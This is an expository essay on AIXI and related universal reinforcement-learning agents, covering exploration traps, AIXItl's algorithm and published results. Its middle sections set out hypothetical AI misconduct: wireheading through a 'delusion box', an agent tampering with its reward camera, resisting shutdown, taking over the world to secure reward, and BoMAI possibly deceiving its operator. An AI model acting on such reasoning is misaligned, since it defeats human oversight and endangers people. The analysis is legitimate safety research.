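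In the staying example, this agent has a one-in-ten chance at each draw of picking the hypothesis that leaving gives a reward of 1, in which case it leaves. The chance that it is still there is 35 per cent after 10 draws and about half a per cent after 50. The agent will eventually leave under any prior that gives the true hypothesis some weight.

Leike and colleagues proved that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment in its class, a property they call asymptotic optimality in mean. The agent does not satisfy the strong form because it has to repeat some experiments infinitely often, and the shortfall each one causes does not shrink with repetition.

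Other agents estimate how much a burst of exploration would change their beliefs, and explore when they expect to learn enough.

| Agent | When it explores | Asymptotic optimality |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | When its mixture expects more reward from exploring | None |
| Thompson sampling | When it draws an environment whose best policy is untried | In mean |
| BayesExp | When expected information exceeds a shrinking threshold | Weak, if the horizon grows slowly enough |
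| Inq | At random, more often when it expects to learn more | Strong, with geometric or similar discounting |

Inq needs randomness because no deterministic policy can satisfy the strong form. Lattimore and Hutter also showed that no computable deterministic policy can satisfy even the weak form, because an environment can run the policy's own program and give a reward of 1 only for actions the policy does not take.

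An exploring agent can do much worse than AIXI when judged by its own prior. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.99, and one of 100 others gives 1 while the remaining 99 give nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever forever and gets 0.01 less per pull than the best lever would give. Thompson sampling tries the other levers until it finds the best one, which takes about 50 pulls on average.

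### The price of exploring enough

In the staying example, Thompson sampling eventually leaves, whichever hypothesis is true. If leaving brings zero reward forever, the agent has trapped itself, but it still counts as asymptotically optimal, as any agent in a trap does. Under the agent's prior, this outcome has a probability of 90 per cent.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the danger is general. Their "No Heaven" assumption is that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches the maximum. Under this assumption, with probability one, every event definable over histories either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes permanently inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer do anything that might destroy it. They proved a slightly weaker version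 for agents that are only weakly asymptotically optimal.

The proof first shows that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every computable course of action in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If it eventually stopped, it would do badly in a computable environment that matches its whole experience so far but in which one more attempt brings maximal reward forever. Strong asymptotic optimality requires it to do well in that environment too. The number of attempts therefore has no limit, and if each carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 5,000 is below 1 per cent. AIQI, the agent described earlier that takes random actions at a fixed rate, has the same problem, because those actions will eventually produce any short fatal sequence that stays available.

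Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's decision to stop exploring reasonable, given their theorem. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

Leike and colleagues also proved a result about regret, which is how much less total reward an agent gets than if it had followed the best policy from the start. Thompson sampling's regret per step goes to zero if mistakes become easy to recover from and the discount meets some conditions. Environments with traps don't meet the recovery requirement.

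In an online discussion of the theorem in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader proposed settling for Bayes-optimality and letting the agent weigh the risks by its own beliefs. The reply was that how much a Bayes-optimal agent explores depends on its prior, and that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter had already proved that this holds for every policy when the agent has a fixed lifetime.

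### Would a natural language avoid the problem?

The usual defence is that a dogmatic prior would have to be chosen deliberately. The online discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests that basing the prior on an ordinary programming language, with nothing strange added, might be enough to produce one, but acknowledges that this is unproven.

This has some merit, since in an ordinary language "leaving brings zero forever" should take about as many bits to write as "leaving brings 1 forever". If the two had equal weight, leaving would be worth 0.5 in the example and the agent would try it at once. But AIXI's choice depends on the total weight of infinitely many programs, which symmetry between two of them does not determine.

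No one has a satisfactory definition of "natural" either. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to rate machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but Müller found that no stable set of ratings exists. Another idea is to require short translators to and from some reference language, but this only moves the choice to the reference language. It also gives weak protection against dogmatic languages, because translating into one can add as few as 10 bits, and the translator in the other direction needs little more than a description of the machine, $\varepsilon$ and $\pi$, which is very short if $\pi$ is "do nothing".

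Hutter proved a positive result for agents whose prior covers only environments with finitely many states, which the agent observes, and in which it can always get from any state to any other. If the agent's horizon also grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, because exploring such an environment takes a fixed number of steps, which becomes a negligible part of the horizon. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can still trap the agent. The result does not carry over to AIXI, whose universal prior also includes environments that punish exploration forever. Under a dogmatic universal prior, AIXI can get stuck in any loop that yields some reward, even if the true environment belongs to this narrower class.

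### Would early experience avoid it?

A contributor to the same discussion proposed a phase of pure learning, in which an operator overrides the agent's choices and makes it try many things. In the staying example, one forced departure that yields a reward of 1 is enough to rule out the hypothesis that leaving brings zero. An operator who controls the rewards could also cut the one for staying to less than 0.1, and the agent would then leave by itself.

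*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that AIXI's value approaches the optimum on a history produced by a policy that explores enough. But the result is only asymptotic, and stopping exploration at the right moment would require knowing the true environment.

No fixed amount of training works for every universal prior. For example, the environment $\nu$ could treat all actions normally for the first million steps and penalise departures from $\pi$ only afterwards. A million steps of forced exploration would then not change the weight of $\nu$. The proponent of the learning phase conceded that a ridiculous prior would take ridiculously long to correct. Another participant objected that some hypotheses are untestable in practice, such as a world just like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun.

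An operator who forces the agent to explore may also force it into a trap. Cohen and colleagues therefore defined an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It lets the mentor choose its actions more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices, and otherwise maximises expected reward under its own beliefs. They proved that if Mentee's horizon is bounded and its prior includes the mentor's policy, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. However, the theorem guarantees only the mentor's level of performance. If the mentor in the staying example never leaves, Mentee can go on collecting 0.2 per step without finding out what leaving would bring.

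## Whether AIXI would take control of its own reward

In any physical machine, something has to measure the reward and deliver it to the agent. The agent can then increase its reward either by doing what its designers intended or by interfering with the measurement. Such interference is called wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from exploiting a badly chosen measure that works as designed. According to the online entry *Delusion Box*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau modeled the idea formally in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011).

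### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the environment into two parts. The inner environment contains everything the designers care about and produces an observation $o^e$ at each step. This observation passes through a "delusion box", which can change it before it reaches the agent. The agent programs the box, so each of its actions consists of a program $d$ for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment, and the agent receives $d(o^e)$. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. The two parts together form a computable environment, so AIXI's mixture already includes environments of this kind.

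Ring and Orseau compared four agents that choose actions as AIXI does but maximise different things.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The sum of its rewards | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, as judged from its observations | Feeds itself observations that meet the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
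| Knowledge-seeking | The number of hypotheses it can rule out, weighted by the prior | Avoids using it consistently |

For the reward-seeking agent, let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves an existing box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which assumes full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

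$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.5, this means a probability above two thirds. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an agent never receives any reward again after trying a box that doesn't exist. If a failed attempt instead loses only one step's reward and shows the agent that the box doesn't exist, an agent with 1,000 steps left and an honest reward of 0.5 per step should try the box once $P$ exceeds 1 in 1,001.

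The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose it needs ten steps to actually reach its goal but could use the box to fake the necessary observations in three. Faking them is worth $P/8$ and reaching the goal is worth $1/1024$, so the agent uses the box when $P$ exceeds $1/128$.

The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it makes errors when predicting a complicated world but none when predicting a sequence it has written itself. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it learns nothing from reading its own output, and the box hides observations that could rule out hypotheses. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent assumes that it knows its true environment, but they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

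An agent that only set its own reward to 1 would be useless but not obviously dangerous. Ring and Orseau therefore added a threat by letting the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the environment can replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives no reward. Because the original agent can set its own reward, it receives 1 exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it maximises the same quantity as an agent designed only to survive.

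The reward-seeking agent is also well placed to survive, because it only needs to alter the reward and can still see the rest of each observation. The prediction-seeking agent has to choose between watching for danger and avoiding prediction errors. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box.

### How an agent might discover the shortcut

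Ring and Orseau assume that the agent already believes the box exists. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that an advanced agent would discover such a shortcut by experiment. Cohen explained the argument on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

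Suppose a magic device displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera records the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. Under the display hypothesis, the reward is the number on the device, and under the camera hypothesis, it is the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models. They make different predictions only if something comes between the device and the camera, such as a piece of paper with a 1 written on it.

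An agent that holds a paper with a 1 on it up to the camera will receive a reward of 1 and discard the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the display. It is right to do so, because the reward is the number the camera sees. From then on, the agent maximises that number, and it needs to stop people from taking the paper away.

The full argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
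2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not initially consider the camera hypothesis vastly less likely than the display hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little.
5. Some course of action available to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward, by taking over the world if necessary.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat people in a contest for that control, if winning is possible.

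AIXI satisfies the first two by definition, since its mixture contains every computable hypothesis and its plans take account of what it will learn. Whether it satisfies the third depends on the prior. For any computable honest policy that keeps earning enough reward, Leike and Hutter's construction gives a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy and never touches the camera. So the argument cannot hold for every version of AIXI. But this doesn't help a designer much, because they would already need the honest policy written as a program.

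Under an ordinary prior, the effect of the third and fourth assumptions depends on the horizon. Suppose the agent honestly earns a reward of 0.6 per step. If the camera hypothesis is true, holding up the paper will give it 1 per step from then on, as long as nobody interferes. If the hypothesis is false, the agent loses 0.1 of reward once by testing it. When the camera hypothesis takes $d$ more bits to write down, the odds against it are $2^d$ to 1, and the test is worthwhile if the agent has more than $2^d/4$ steps left.

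| Extra bits for the camera hypothesis | Steps needed to justify the test | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 | About 4 minutes |
| 20 | 262,144 | About 3 days |
| 100 | About $3\times10^{29}$ | About $10^{22}$ years |

An agent that already earned 0.99 honestly would need 40 times as many steps, because it would have less to gain.

Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for an agent that only plays chess, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games and could be tampered with. But an agent that works in the real world needs a detailed model of computers and cameras anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

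The interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, in which reward is what the camera sees except when the designers signal that it does not count. Enough such measures might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and Cohen thought the approach worth investigating.

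### From the signal to power

One interviewer asked why the agent would not just change the memory cell that stores its reward, which seems easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that this would not protect the agent from being switched off the next day, so with a long horizon it would still need to deal with people. Any noticeable action short of a takeover would be a poor strategy, because people would shut the agent down.

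Even after a takeover, the agent would have no reason to stop making its reward more secure. It would do better to build a comet defence if that raised its chance of full reward for the next million years from 0.999999 to 0.9999999. The argument therefore ends in a conflict over resources. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises this conclusion as an agent that outcompetes people for energy and leaves them none for growing food. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

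Cohen agreed in an interview that an agent convinced of the display hypothesis, rather than the camera hypothesis, might also seek power, to make sure that the world stayed good. The third assumption therefore determines what the agent tries to control, while its desire for power comes from a long horizon combined with the belief that someone might otherwise intervene. An agent with a short horizon, such as one with a discount factor of 0.9, has almost no reason to build a comet defence.

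The fifth and sixth assumptions are about the world, so they don't follow from AIXI's definition. AIXI's actions are symbols on a tape, and whether any sequence of them could lead to a takeover depends on what the tape is connected to. An interviewer pointed out that powerful groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is hard. He was less convinced by the idea of using other advanced agents as guards. If the guards would also seize their rewards given the chance, he argued, a stronger agent could win them over just by offering them full reward forever. This argument applies only if the guards are also long-term reward maximisers.

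Designers could also try to build agents that violate one of the earlier assumptions. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second, but he expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy that assumption. He has also studied a pessimistic agent, which judges each course of action by the lowest reward that any of its plausible models predicts. If it considers enough models, one of them will predict low reward for anything sufficiently new, so the agent avoids radical actions.

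Another approach is to shorten the agent's horizon and remove its opportunity to influence the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), by Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter, describes BoMAI, an agent that shares a sealed room with a human operator and maximises only the reward it receives before the door opens. Power outside the room is useless to it because its rewards are fixed before any outside plan could take effect. This requires that nothing leaks out while the door is closed and that the agent cannot prolong the episode, for example by breaking the clock that ends it. The agent must also believe that outside events cannot affect its rewards. The result concerns its eventual behaviour, because it has to learn this. Its predictions become accurate for the actions it takes, but its beliefs about other actions depend on its prior and the models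 it considers. BoMAI might still deceive the operator to obtain reward.

### When death counts as zero

A reward-seeking agent also needs to survive in order to keep receiving reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out when shifting every reward produces the reversal described earlier, from avoiding death to seeking it. They read missing probability as death, so the probability of death after an action is:

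$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

Martin and colleagues proved that death in this sense is worth the same as an inescapable state in which every reward is zero.

They then considered an agent that knows its environment and can take an action for which $L$ equals 1, so that death is certain. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a non-zero value, the agent will not take the fatal action. If all rewards are negative, it will always take the fatal action, because death is worth 0 and everything else is worth less.

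For example, suppose a machine can keep working for a reward of 0.7 per step or switch itself off, and its designers then subtract 1 from every reward. The last column shows what happens if the machine keeps receiving percepts with the lowest possible reward after it switches off, instead of receiving no more percepts.

| Range of rewards | Keep working | Switch off, percepts end | Switch off, lowest reward forever |
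|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −1 |

If percepts continue, the change lowers the value of both options by 1 and the machine keeps working. If they end, the value of switching off stays at 0, so the machine switches itself off. Subtracting any number greater than 0.7 would have the same effect.

Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a safety mechanism. An agent that receives them would have an incentive to destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem. A delusion box, which lets the agent set its own reward, would also weaken the mechanism. If rewards run from −1 to 0 and the agent can set its own to 0, living forever is worth exactly as much to it as dying.

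AIXI does not know its environment, and surviving makes it underestimate danger because it can never observe its own death, the only event that would be evidence of danger. Suppose it initially considers two hypotheses equally likely, and they make the same predictions except that one includes a 1 per cent risk of death at each step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds in favour of the risky hypothesis by 0.99, so after 500 steps the probability it assigns to that hypothesis has fallen from 50 per cent to about 0.65 per cent. If the risky hypothesis is true, the risk at the next step is still 1 per cent.

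Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimated risk of death from the actions it takes falls to zero, even if the true risk does not. The result does not cover actions it avoids. If AIXI stays away from a cliff, it never gets evidence about whether jumping would be fatal, so it can go on believing that the jump would kill it. Similarly, if people could switch an agent off but never did, it would become confident that they would leave it running as long as it behaved as before. It would learn much less about what they would do if it covered the camera. The risk it sees of being switched off might therefore continue to discourage tampering, unless it found a plan that prevented people from responding.

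This assumes that AIXI does not expect to receive blank percepts after being switched off. If it does, its attitude to being switched off depends on the reward it expects those percepts to contain.

### Whether Self-AIXI seeks power for its own sake

In these arguments, power is only a means to reward. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that universal agents also seek power directly. Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions with a self-model $\zeta$ instead of optimising them.

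Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the resulting history. An agent in a room with four doors to four different places has two bits of empowerment over its next step, and an agent in a room with no doors has none.

Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI's rule for choosing actions:

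$$\arg\max_a\left\{Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}\right\}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. They then write "variational empowerment", an approximation to empowerment, as

$$\mathcal{E} = I-\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information and each $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the self-model predicts the optimal policy's next action. This error is zero if the prediction is perfect. As Self-AIXI learns, they argue, the errors disappear and $\mathcal{E}$ rises to its maximum, so an agent that learns to act optimally also maximises empowerment.

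The conclusion does not follow, because eliminating the errors makes $\mathcal{E}$ equal to $I$ without necessarily increasing $I$. Suppose the optimal policy always turns left, and the self-model's probability for this rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The error falls from 0.69 to 0.01, so $\mathcal{E}$ rises because the agent predicts its own behaviour better, even though it has no more control over its surroundings than before.

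An agent can also predict itself perfectly and still choose to have very little control. Suppose one room has no exit and gives a reward of 1 per step, while another has four doors but never leads to more than 0.9 per step. AIXI chooses the room without an exit, and a self-model that predicts this has no error. If we compute $I$ from AIXI's own policy, as some of the paper's equations do, the mutual information for the next step is zero in every room, because AIXI's next action is already certain.

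In their abstract, Hayashi and Takahashi describe the added term as one of Self-AIXI's established terms, but they note that setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the original agent. Computing the term requires the optimal policy, which Self-AIXI is supposed to approach by learning. The term's sign also appears to be wrong. Suppose the optimal policy goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while the self-model gives each action 0.5. With a positive $\lambda$, the term subtracts $0.59\lambda$ from the value of left and adds $1.61\lambda$ to the value of right, which pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. The appendix at one point makes $\lambda$ negative, which would correct the sign.

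Their claim that the errors disappear also goes beyond what Catt and colleagues proved, which is that Self-AIXI's value converges to AIXI's under certain conditions. The two agents' actions need not converge, because if two actions are equally good, AIXI may always choose one and Self-AIXI the other.

Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments, but they illustrate the drive they have in mind with an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one with many options and one with few. They suggest that a pure reward maximiser might be indifferent, while an empowerment-seeking agent would choose the region with more options. But AIXI also considers long-term reward, so it will choose that region too if it expects the extra options to lead to higher rewards later, for the familiar reason that power is useful for obtaining reward.

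## AIXItl: how the bounded version works and how it would act

No program can compute AIXI, but uncomputability comes in degrees. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter placed AIXI on a standard scale. The lowest level holds the computable functions, for which a program prints the answer and stops. The next level holds the limit-computable functions, for which a program prints a preliminary answer and keeps revising it. The answers get arbitrarily close to the right one, but the program gives no sign of how close they are. Above that level, a program can approximate functions this way only if it has an oracle that reports whether other programs halt.

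Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not computable under any universal prior. If it were, an environment could run AIXI's program to predict its actions, give no reward while AIXI followed the predictions, and give a reward of 1 forever after it deviated. AIXI would learn to expect no reward from following its own policy, while the expected value of deviating would always be at least this environment's weight in the mixture, which never falls. This is the same contradiction as in the earlier proof that AIXI stops exploring.

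The table gives upper limits on how uncomputable each version is.

| Version of AIXI | Exact best action | Small loss accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | One level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| Discounted, all rewards count | One level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| Discounted, original definition | Two levels above limit computable | One level above limit computable |

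The original infinite-horizon definition counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the percepts stop, while another gives a single reward of 0.01 and the percepts continue forever. Under this definition, the agent chooses the 0.01. For some universal machines, this version is not limit computable even if the agent is allowed to be slightly worse than optimal. Also counting rewards in futures that end removes both problems.

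The exact agent is harder to compute than the approximate one because two actions can be equally good. Hutter wrote in 2003 that a program could produce a series of trial actions that eventually settles on AIXI's action, which is true when one action is strictly the best. When two are tied, their estimated values can keep overtaking each other, so the program may never settle. A program that accepts a small loss can keep its current choice until another action leads by a clear margin, so it changes its choice only finitely often. The accepted loss can shrink towards zero as the agent ages.

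Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent has to be at least limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that a version of BayesExp, the agent that explores when it expects to learn enough, is limit computable too. But a preliminary answer of unknown quality is of little use to an agent that has to act by a deadline. Hutter's AIXItl is an attempt to do better with a fixed amount of computation.

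### Cutting down the mixture

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to keep the expectimax search but use fewer hypotheses. Hutter considered a mixture of only the probabilistic environments that can be described in at most $l$ bits and computed in at most $t$ steps. Choosing an action then takes time of order $2^l \cdot t$, multiplied by the number of futures in the search.

Hutter expected this agent to do at least as well as any agent that searches exhaustively using just one of these environments. That is a low standard, since a chess program that examines every continuation plays very poorly when given a reasonable time for each move. Good chess programs take shortcuts and reuse earlier work, and the comparison does not include them. He therefore made AIXItl search through policies instead, written as programs that may choose their actions in any way.

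### The algorithm

Each candidate program $p$ reads the history and prints two things, an action and a number $w$. The number is the program's claim about how much reward it would collect from now until the horizon, averaged over AIXI's full mixture $\xi$. A program is valid if it never overstates this value:

$$w^p_k(h_{<k}) \le V^p_\xi(h_{<k}) \quad \text{for every step } k \text{ and every history } h_{<k}$$

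AIXItl has three limits, namely $l$ for the length of a program, $t$ for its running time per cycle and $l_P$ for the length of a proof. It works as follows:

1. Generate every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it encodes a proof, in some fixed logical system, that a program is valid. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If it prints nothing within $t$ steps in some cycle, stop it for that cycle and enter a claim of 0 with an arbitrary action.
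4. Run all the remaining programs on the actual history, including programs that would have acted differently earlier on.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
6. Add the action and the new percept to the history, and return to step 4.

The first three steps happen once, before the agent's first action. A claim of 0 is safe when rewards are never negative. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives an earlier statement of the algorithm, in which a program that runs out of time gets a claim of minus infinity.

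The proofs are there because no program can compute $V^p_\xi$, so AIXItl cannot check a claim by working out the true value. It can check a proof, though, and some valid programs are easy to construct. One can approximate the value from below by running more and more environment programs and adding up their contributions. A policy program that does this for a fixed number of steps, and claims only the total so far, can never overstate. With more steps, such claims approach the highest value that any policy can have. (As in the AIXI equation, Hutter leaves out the division by the total weight of the matching hypotheses, which here would spoil the approximation from below. The examples use normalised values because they are easier to read.)

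### What it would cost

The time per cycle is of order $2^l \cdot t$. With $l = 30$, there are $2^{30}$, or about a billion, possible programs of that length. If all of them were valid and each ran for a million steps, one action would take about $10^{15}$ steps. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would need 12 days, or 35 years with $l = 40$. A 30-bit program is shorter than four characters of text, which is too short to do anything interesting.

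Setting up takes far longer, because there are $2^{l_P}$ strings to check and each check takes time of order $l_P^2$. If the limit $l_P$ is just 100 bits, or about 12 characters, this takes about $10^{34}$ steps, or $4\times10^{17}$ years on the same computer. Hutter expects $l_P$ to be much larger than $l$ in practice, since a proof about a program has to contain a description of the program.

AIXItl's own code is short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the three limits. But it is too slow to be one of its own candidates, because in each cycle it runs up to $2^l$ programs, each of which may use the full time $t$.

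### The theorem and a small vote

Hutter's optimality theorem concerns any program $p$ that meets three conditions. It has at most $l$ bits, it takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, and a proof of at most $l_P$ bits establishes that it is valid. AIXItl is then "effectively more or equally intelligent" than $p$, which means that after every history its claim is at least as high:

$$w^{\text{AIXItl}}_k(h_{<k}) \ge w^p_k(h_{<k}) \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and } h_{<k}$$

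AIXItl selects the program with the highest claim and takes that claim as its own, so the theorem follows almost immediately. The order compares only the agents' claims, not the reward they would collect in the true environment or even their average reward under the mixture.

Suppose three programs take part.

| Program | Action | Claim | Proof of validity | True value under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
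| A | Left | 0.4 | Yes | 0.80 |
| B | Right | 0.7 | Yes | 0.75 |
| C | Left | 0.9 | None | 0.95 |

AIXItl excludes C during the set-up, compares A's claim of 0.4 with B's claim of 0.7, and goes right. The theorem holds because 0.7 is at least as high as both admissible claims, but B has the lowest true value of the three. C never overstates its value, but no proof within the length limit establishes this. A longer proof may exist, or there may be none at all. A has a proof, but it underestimates its value so much that B's claim is higher. Hutter calls this a "best vote", in contrast to majority voting, which would have gone left here.

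A mailing-list contributor quoted in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* loosely paraphrased the result as meaning that AIXItl is as intelligent as any other program of bounded length, up to constant factors. This paraphrase leaves out the proofs and treats a comparison of claims as a comparison of intelligence. Hutter's own rough summary is about as generous, stating that if any computable solution to the problems of AI exists, AIXItl is one, though he then lists the limitations. The theorem also doesn't cover games in which others inspect or copy the agent, which the next section discusses.

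### When control passes from one program to another

AIXItl holds a new vote in every cycle, so a program that starts a strategy may not get to finish it. Hutter compares this to a game of chess in which one player has to continue another's strategy. Changing players is usually harmless between games but often harmful in the middle of one.

A valid program may also understate its value by any amount, and the amount may change over time. Suppose program A has a strategy worth 0.7, with all the reward arriving near the end, and outputs an estimate of 0.7 in the first cycle. AIXItl takes A's action. In the second cycle the history is longer, so A can compute only a less complete estimate within $t$ steps. It outputs 0.2, although its strategy is still worth 0.7. Program B outputs 0.3, its true value, so AIXItl switches to B. If AIXItl keeps following B, it receives 0.3 after estimating 0.7.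 The theorem still holds, because AIXItl used the highest available estimate in both cycles.

AIXItl as a whole can therefore overstate its value even though every program in it has a proof that it does not. A stricter condition on the candidates would prevent this:

$$w^p_k \le \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\,r_k + w^p_{k+1}\,\right]$$

Under this condition, a program's claim is never more than its expected next reward plus its own expected next claim. When AIXItl switches programs, the new program's claim is at least as high as the old one's. By backward induction from the horizon, AIXItl's value is therefore at least what it claimed. Hutter's definition of validity doesn't require this condition.

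### Whether AIXItl plans

None of the six steps involves looking ahead. AIXItl generates strings, runs programs and picks the largest number. The selection step resembles the form of AIXI that compares whole policies and takes the best, since each candidate is a policy. But AIXI's definition includes calculating each policy's value, whereas AIXItl reads the values from the programs' output. Any planning therefore has to happen inside the programs that produce those values.

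One place planning can occur is inside the candidate programs. The winning program might run an expectimax search or sample possible futures, but it might also look up its action in a table. The other programs may plan too, but their plans matter only because the winner has to claim a higher value than they do.

The looking ahead can also happen in the proof. In the earlier two-lever example, trying the risky lever first and sticking with it if it gives a reward has an expected total of $(2m-1)/3$ with $m$ pulls left. A program could follow this rule and print that number without any search. The proof that the program never overstates its expected total would have to show that the rule earns that much on average, which is the calculation expectimax would have made. AIXItl would then have looked ahead before the first pull, by finding the proof in a blind search through strings.

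Hutter thought the procedure captures one aspect of human thinking. A person considers several reactions, estimates the consequences of each as well as time allows, and picks the best. He said AIXItl is slower but its output is no worse. I find no support in the theorem for the claim about output, since the theorem ranks programs by their claimed rewards rather than by the rewards they earn.

Whether AIXItl plans depends on which candidate program wins and on what "planning" means. If planning is a procedure, AIXItl plans in any cycle where some candidate does. If planning is a pattern in behaviour, AIXItl shows it only to the extent that the provable estimates reflect what later actions could achieve.

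### How its behaviour would differ from AIXI's

A program's claim must never overstate its value, so it can count only rewards the program has established. AIXItl therefore in effect treats every unverified hypothesis as yielding no reward. This affects exploration, because AIXItl prefers actions whose benefits are easy to prove, even where AIXI would expect more from another action. With ten pulls left, the safe lever is worth 5.00 in total and trying the risky one first is worth 6.33, so AIXI tries the risky lever. Suppose the highest provable claim is only 4.8 for candidates that start with the risky lever, but the full 5.00 for one that stays with the safe lever. AIXItl then chooses the safe lever.

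The same bias works against skilled programs that cannot justify their actions. A neural network that plays Go very well but outputs no estimate of its value can enter the vote with a claim of 0, which is trivially valid, but AIXItl will ignore it whenever another program in the vote claims more. Hutter doubted that complex policies ever produce good actions without some sort of justification, but he accepted that the justification might not translate into a bound on expected reward within a reasonable time.

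AIXItl also depends on the prior, as AIXI does, because validity is defined using the same mixture. Under a dogmatic prior, a program that departs from the favoured policy cannot output a high estimate of its own value and still be valid.

AIXI and AIXItl differ most when they face encrypted messages. RSA encryption uses a public number that is the product of two large primes, and decrypting a message requires those primes. A short program can find them by trying every possibility, so AIXI has very little to learn, and the running time doesn't matter. AIXItl can decrypt the message only if some candidate does so within $t$ steps. Hutter noted that a long enough set-up would in theory find the primes once and for all, but that no practical one would.

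### The hash game

An online essay, *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, describes a game meant to exploit this weakness. In each round the agent sees a random-looking string $h$ of 512 bits, presses button 0 or button 1, and then sees a string $s$ of 256 bits for which SHA512($s$) = $h$. SHA-512 is a hash function, so $h$ is quick to compute from $s$, but there is no known practical way to find $s$ from $h$. Button 1 pays a dollar and button 0 pays nothing, whatever the strings are.

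AIXI should nearly always press 1, although the essay does not prove this. The shortest descriptions of the history store each $s$ and compute $h$ from it, which takes 256 random bits per round instead of 512. They also include the simple rule that pressing button 1 gives reward.

AIXItl has to choose after seeing $h$ but before seeing $s$. At most one 512-bit string in $2^{256}$ is the hash of a 256-bit string. A valid claim cannot simply assume that the current $h$ is such a hash, so it may have to rest on hypotheses that store $h$ as an arbitrary string and make the current round an exception to the pattern of all earlier rounds. Under such a hypothesis, button 1 might give the reward as usual, or button 0 might give it instead in this round.

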